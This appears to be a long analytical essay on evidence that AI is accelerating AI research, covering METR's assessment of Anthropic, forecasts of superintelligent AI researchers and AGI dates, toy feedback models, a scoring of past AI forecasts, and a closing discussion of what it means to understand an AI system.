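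METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

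This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at the first Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern. Anyone outside the company who tried to repeat the measurement could therefore have reached a different answer in good faith.

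METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps ≈80%". Other factors had probably contributed more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts might still disagree if they saw an unredacted version.

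The redactions are a good reason to treat the 80% as expert testimony rather than a measurement. The testimony is fairly credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose model of AI progress often comes up in this debate, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private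 version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for a forecast, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

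### From twice the progress to superintelligence within a year

Cotra (2026) draws on METR's figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and argues that AI must speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through bigger training runs and better methods, and researchers mainly contribute the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. For instance, if methods normally supply half of all progress, tripling their rate of improvement gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 times the normal rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

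Finding better methods takes both labour and computers to test ideas on. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of improvement in methods = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12.

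An uplift of 10 in this sense means that every researcher does ten days of work, including the thinking and the talking, each calendar day. This is much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because colleagues would have to spend time in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration and proposes a test for it. A company with an uplift of 4 should be indifferent between having its AI and living in a world without AI where its technical staff magically do four hours of work every hour.

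Better models should speed researchers up further, which should produce better models sooner. Cotra extrapolates that if this acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it assumes no obstacles. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became uneasy about them. He doesn't believe the large uplifts. Under a model by Greenblatt, an uplift of 7 implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

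OpenAI asked its researchers something similar. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use current frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true uplift to be slightly higher. Because the question compares current models with GPT-5.2, the 1.3 leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, the large gap between 1.3 and 12 suggests that people answer very differently when asked what they would sacrifice for AI than when asked how many times faster it makes them.

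His other objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. When he assumes that compute grows in step with AI uplift, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

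It is a good objection, though Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for it. Whether that compute lowers AI's share also depends partly on how you count, because AI was still the reason to buy the machines. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a software-only loop can speed up as fast as the software improves, while a loop that needs more chips at each turn can go no faster than somebody can pay for and install them.

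### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the lab's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had climbed at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

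Code was evidently not what had been holding DeepMind back, or letting AI write most of it would have made a visible difference.

By the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different. In an interview he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. Such help could be a major factor without speeding up progress, if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The situation may also have changed since October. An interview about a company's successful products is weaker evidence than a measured index, so the October finding should carry more weight until Google publishes a new figure.

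Anthropic may be accelerating while Google is not. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers would be consistent with this. But Tadepalli points out that Google's newest public models have largely caught up with its competitors', though Google was far behind six months earlier. If AI-driven research were already decisive, the lab that benefited least from it should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that Google's internal models may still be behind. Google could also have caught up by spending more, which would support his view that compute matters about as much as help from AI.

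### Six ways to get to SAR

METR's assessment was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project's forecasters revised their dates. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

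The simplest method is a straight-line extrapolation of the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. It assumes progress stays at its current pace and gets no further boost from automation.

A second method takes the uplift that Anthropic's staff report and assumes it grows exponentially. This gives mid-2028, the latest date of the set. Lifland and colleagues suspect that exponential growth is too slow but that the staff may be exaggerating, and these errors would shift the date in opposite directions.

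Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development AI handles at each level of automation. If those curves continue, they reach SAR in late 2027. Todd did a similar extrapolation and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of the year.

The fourth method relates uplift to the Epoch index. Each point on the index seems to bring a larger proportional gain in research speed than earlier points did, and the forecasters assume that this gain per point will keep growing at a constant rate. This gives a date for SAR of December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up is therefore recent.

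They also use a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year and therefore SAR sometime in 2027. That forecast depends on a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI very rapidly on a fixed stock of chips.

The last method uses the full AI Futures Model but discards every simulated future in which AI's speed-up doesn't match METR's estimate. Half of the remaining futures reach SAR by February 2027, three months after the forecast came out. Requiring the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November makes the dates later, because it rules out many of the futures with the steepest growth.

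February 2027 is less reliable than the other dates. The model had given a speed-up of 1.7 a very low probability, and the few simulated futures that reach it tend to have other extreme settings too. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. A better model might have reached 1.7 with less extreme settings and then slowed down. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

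The dates from the simpler methods fall within about a year of one another, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate, on what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity, or on both. An error in either would shift several dates at once.

After weighing everything, all of the forecasters expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

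### A toy model of feedback

Most of these methods depend on how strongly progress feeds on itself, and a single equation is enough to show why. Let x be the progress made since November 2026, measured in years at the historical pace, and let t be calendar time in years:

dx/dt = 1.7 × 2^(x/k)

Progress starts at 1.7 times the historical pace. The pace then doubles each time AI advances by another k years' worth of old-style progress, so a small k means strong feedback. The time needed to cover a distance D is:

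t = k / (1.7 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−D/k))

Without feedback, the answer is D divided by 1.7. The distance to any real milestone is unknown, so the table uses distances of four and eight years.

| Progress needed, at the historical pace | No feedback | Weak feedback (k = 8) | Strong feedback (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.35 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 8 years | 4.7 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |

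For a milestone four years away, the date ranges from early 2028 to spring 2029, and for one eight years away, from mid-2028 to mid-2031. With strong feedback, doubling the distance adds only about four months. The choice of milestone therefore matters little for people who believe in strong feedback, but a great deal for everyone else.

Estimating k takes at least two measurements of the pace at different times. The figures that Lifland and colleagues used, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, imply that k is about 1.4. Four years of progress would then take about one year, much as in Cotra's extrapolation. But if the speed-up in May was 1.5, k would be about 4.4 and the same progress would take 1.7 years. METR's range for its headline figure, 1.3 to 3, is several times wider than the difference between 1.2 and 1.5, and nobody has measured k well enough to choose between these answers.

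The value of k could also change. It is the net result of AI getting better at research and research getting harder, and the second effect could outweigh the first. If the pace halved with every eight years' worth of progress instead of doubling, four years of progress would take 2.8 years, longer than with no feedback.

A shortage of compute, by contrast, could leave the date of SAR almost unchanged and still delay whatever SAR is supposed to build. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour on the same machines speeds up software progress only about 3.5 times. Suppose such limits keep the overall pace from exceeding three times the historical rate. With k = 2, the first four years of progress would then take 1.5 years instead of 1.3, but the first ten would take 3.5 instead of 1.6.

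Some limit has to exist, because with k = 2 and no limit the equation gives an infinite pace after 1.7 years.

### Who expects what

The forecasts below are all from October and November 2026. Legg's, the newest public forecast from a founder of Google DeepMind, comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The figures for Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, come from a podcast discussion that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

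| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that leads to AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
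| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |

The widest gap in the table, between Legg's 2028 and Erdil's 2040, comes mostly from different definitions. A system could do everything an ordinary person can do at a desk and still be far from automating the whole economy, so one person could consistently hold both views. The different definitions also obscure a disagreement between Legg and Hassabis. Hassabis means full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after the minimal kind. If minimal AGI arrives around the end of 2027, Legg would expect full AGI between about 2030 and 2033, while Hassabis expects it by 2028 or 2029. So Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg, even though his date in the table is later.

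Some of the remaining difference between forecast dates comes from the conditions the forecasts assume. Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast what happens if nobody slows down. Someone who shared all their technical views but expected governments to intervene would give later dates.

Kokotajlo and Erdil, on the other hand, disagree about a fact. They gave different probabilities for the same event by the same deadline because they disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is. Erdil puts the chance of one in the next three years at 10% to 20% and thinks the evidence doesn't support more. Kokotajlo thinks one is more likely than not. He gives slightly better than even odds that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects known weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear soon afterwards. Both think even a 20% chance calls for serious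 preparation.

In the discussion, Erdil describes such an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the historical pace. The toy model reaches that pace before 2029 only if k is below about 2.7. Of the two values of k estimated from METR's figures, 1.4 meets that condition and 4.4 does not.

Tadepalli raises the separate question of whether more AI research is enough to get from SAR to TED-AI. This is a factual question, but even a perfect measurement of k inside AI research would not answer it. The AI Futures Model treats the step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up research also brings TED-AI closer. Sceptics reply that AI would need data from medicine, law or management that research inside an AI company cannot supply. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its assessment has no bearing on this dispute. A reader could accept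 all of METR's numbers, expect SAR in 2027, and still reasonably put TED-AI in the 2030s.

More measurements should narrow down k, but slowly. In the toy model, the pace in May 2027 would be 2.4 times the historical rate with k = 2 and 1.8 times with k = 8. Both figures fit inside the confidence interval that METR gave for Anthropic's index this autumn. By November 2027 they would be 4.1 and 2.0, which METR could easily tell apart. But if k = 2, AI would have covered almost two-thirds of a four-year distance by then, and the rest would take about three months.

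## How well past AI forecasts have done

To be scored, a forecast must name a quantity, a deadline, and a probability or a range. The question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, is easy to score. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original maths problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 40%, so the answer was no, although AI passed 85% within the next nine months.

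Altman's suggestion that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 is much harder to score, because it gives no quantity and a claim that something might happen can't be proved wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as a miss. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rate their own scenario's description of AIs functioning more like employees in 2025 as fairly accurate.

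For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

Around the start of 2025, 421 people took an AI Digest survey on how far AI would get that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts of the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by.

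A simple way to check a numerical forecast is to divide the actual change by the change people expected. The last column below shows this ratio for the rest of the survey.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
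| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, but they still underestimated revenue by half, partly because the starting figure was outdated. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

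The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's score of 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Later respondents forecast much higher scores.

### Too slow in 2026

In August 2025 Todd joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions). He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic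 than most of the panel's.

Revenue again grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

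He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on an exponential trend it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

The panel had similar trouble with METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when it opened, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (The slope of Opus 4.6 implies only 2 hours 40 minutes for the best models of November,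 so that estimate is probably a little low.)

The experts' median forecast was that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in early 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to review and graded his own forecasts, but most of the outcomes are public numbers. A bigger problem is that the misses aren't independent. Stronger models score higher in both maths and programming and also sell better, so a long list of underestimates may contain only one or two real surprises, mainly that the faster trend continued.

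### A maths forecast that was 28 years out

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a $1 million prize.

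AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it solved the Riemann hypothesis. AI use in ordinary mathematical work also grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new maths preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

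Forecasters with more recent information did only somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first working paper, gives a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get this right, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

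Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so this miss alone doesn't discredit Todd's judgment. The researchers' median forecast was a 50% chance within 29 years, and the event took 21 months, so their miss is harder to excuse.

Whether a result fulfils a forecast can depend on the forecast's exact wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. A mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof should satisfy the panel's wording but not Metaculus'.

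### How the wording moves AGI dates

AI Impacts also asks researchers to forecast milestones closer to AGI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question, the median was 2116 for full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation.

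*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time economic deployment takes once the capability exists. But in both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Researchers seem to become more cautious when they picture a whole job instead of separate tasks.

Both dates were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

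The medians also depend on how AI Impacts processes the answers. It asks some respondents for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment calls. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. A date around mid-century was the usual answer long before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that respondents to their poll, first published in 2014, gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

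The Forecasting Research Institute used a more exact definition of AGI in spring 2026. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI exists. The experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

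These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts were therefore giving AGI by 2050 about a 40% chance (half of 80%) rather than even odds. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, in answer to a question worded almost the same as AI Impacts' question. The choice of people to ask can therefore also move the date by almost two decades.

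### Predictions that came too early

The recent run of underestimates is unusual in the history of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had resolved five by September 2026, four of them as misses. The misses were Altman's prediction, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025.

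The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, many of which are overstated, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI predictions come true. Some of the misses were much closer than others. AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so Amodei was probably wrong by a year or two. But hospitals still employ radiologists a decade after Hinton's remark.

Forecasts of the wider economic effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he found none in October 2026. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is still correct to think of AI's effects as those of a normal technology, unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break. But an economy usually changes little in 18 months, so this success is weak evidence about the 2030s. Revenue has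 also grown fast, which shows that customers are finding more uses for AI than even the optimists expected.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers to be graded in detail. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it in February 2026 by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in their scenario. If something takes six months in the scenario and nine in reality, real progress is moving at about 67% of the scenario's pace.

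Overall, they found that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse indicator. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve they had published, which contained an error, and at 104% when measured against a corrected curve.

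More data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. This is a good score for a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, but the slower pace still affects the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

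In February, AI's contribution to software research was one of the measures on which reality lagged behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November findings that reality is now five months ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up overall progress.

### How far the medians moved

Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that when work on *AI 2027* began, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median forecast. The authors' medians were already later than that by publication, and they moved later still during 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responded to news reports about the delay and described the shifts as gradual. The forecast dates then began to move earlier.

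| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, which is harder | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland's expectations therefore moved by at least two years in three months. Nothing in the August update suggested this change. Lifland and colleagues wrote in it that they felt "somewhat more confident" and that three methods gave similar dates. Even the update's most aggressive version gave November's speed-up less than a 4% chance.

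Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but changes that always go in the same direction are a bad sign, because the forecasters could have anticipated them. In 2025 these forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, so their changes don't show that problem. They also acknowledged the uncertainty in their August ranges. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, which includes late 2027. However, a 43-year range is too wide to be much help with planning.

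Other forecasters have been no steadier. In the comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster placed himself between the two authors, then checked his own numbers and corrected himself, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Mowshowitz records that in November several well-known commentators also moved their dates earlier. They were largely reacting to the same METR assessment, so they may all have to move their dates later again if METR overestimated how much AI contributed to the speed-up.

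Forecasters also disagree about how much progress will accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple in the next few years, with two years bringing as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters put it at 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes 8% look low but doesn't settle the question.

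In 2025 and 2026, people who expected AI progress to slow down were repeatedly wrong, which is good evidence that AI's abilities will keep growing. It is weaker evidence for moving every AGI forecast earlier, because the errors were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, and predicting those accurately doesn't seem to depend on having the right date for AGI. When Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, the two groups had predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about equally well.

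## What counts as understanding an AI system

People who predict that we will understand AI in time seldom name a quantity or a deadline, which makes their forecasts hard to score. "Understand" can also mean at least five different things, and someone can have one kind of understanding without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Five kinds of understanding

| What the person understands | What they can do that others can't | Test |
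|---|---|---|
| How training produces capability | Say before a training run which abilities it will produce, and which change to the data would remove one | Publish the predictions first, then compare them with the finished model |
| The mechanism inside the model | Alter a chosen part of the network and get the intended change in behaviour, with little else disturbed | Predict the effects of an alteration before making it |
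| How the model will behave in new situations | Predict what it will do in cases unlike any that people have tried | Compare the predictions with those of someone who knows only the model's past results |
| Why it took one particular action | Name a detail that would have changed the action if it had been different | Rerun the model many times with and without that detail |
| What its output means | Restate the output, apply it to a new case and find an error that someone has planted in it | Ask questions that the output doesn't answer directly |

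OpenAI has partly passed the test on training. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss (roughly, its average error in guessing the next piece of text) from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted the pass rate on some programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. A lower loss usually means a better model, but researchers can't tell from the loss what the model will be better at.

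Understanding a model's mechanism and predicting its behaviour are also separate skills. An experienced dog trainer can predict what a dog will do next without knowing any neuroscience, and a researcher might trace exactly how a model adds two numbers but have no idea how it will respond to an angry customer. The baseline in the behaviour test matters because easy predictions are weak evidence of understanding. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 95% of the time.

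Explanations of single actions are easy to invent and fairly easy to check. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder and an engineer blames the word "temp" in the folder's name. If the agent deletes the folder in 60 of 100 reruns with that name and in five of 100 with another name, the explanation is good. If the counts are 60 and 58, it is wrong, even if it sounded sensible. Even when the explanation is good, there is about a one in 12 chance that the agent would have deleted the folder that time under the other name too. A model's own explanation of its action needs the same test.

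Understanding an output requires no knowledge of the system that produced it. A doctor can judge an AI's diagnosis without knowing what a neural network is. Of the five kinds of understanding, this is the only one most users need, as long as they can still judge the outputs.

### Who has to understand

If one expert can pass a test, the knowledge exists, but that expert may change jobs or work for the company that sells the model. A research field's understanding is more secure because newcomers can learn from published work and specialists can each understand a part of the system. The specialists' knowledge still has to fit together, and someone has to notice when it doesn't.

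Courts, regulators and company boards need to be able to tell a good explanation of an AI system from a bad one and act on the good one, but they don't need to trace circuits themselves. One could test this by giving regulators pairs of expert reports on the same model, with one report in each pair subtly wrong, and seeing whether they pick the correct one more often than chance.

An AI might also be the only thing that can explain another AI. People gain understanding from its explanation if they can then pass the relevant test without its help. If they can't, the explaining AI may still be a useful instrument, like a smoke detector, but they need grounds for trusting it.

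Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, which requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI in mathematics, told the magazine that a paper's author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took the blame for mistakes and could answer questions. Now that an AI can do some of this work, a paper may be left with nobody who can answer questions about it.

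### Opacity, transparency and intellectual debt

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, in which a computer performs far more steps than anyone could follow. He argued that because scientists accept results they can't retrace, a theory of knowledge built around human abilities no longer fits how science works.

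Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque today and clear next year, or clear to only one specialist. But knowing everything relevant about a process is an extremely high standard. Hardly anybody knows that much about a pocket calculator, and people are right to trust one. The definition also doesn't specify which facts are relevant. Developers can already read every weight in a language model, so they must be missing something other than the individual steps.

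Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) helps to say what. She divides transparency into three forms:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the procedure that the whole system follows.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

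An ordinary programmer starts from an algorithm, but the developers of a language model mostly don't know what algorithm it uses, even though they have the code and can record every number in a run. A complete record of a run therefore doesn't explain why the model acted as it did, much as a film of every move in a chess game doesn't explain the winner's strategy.

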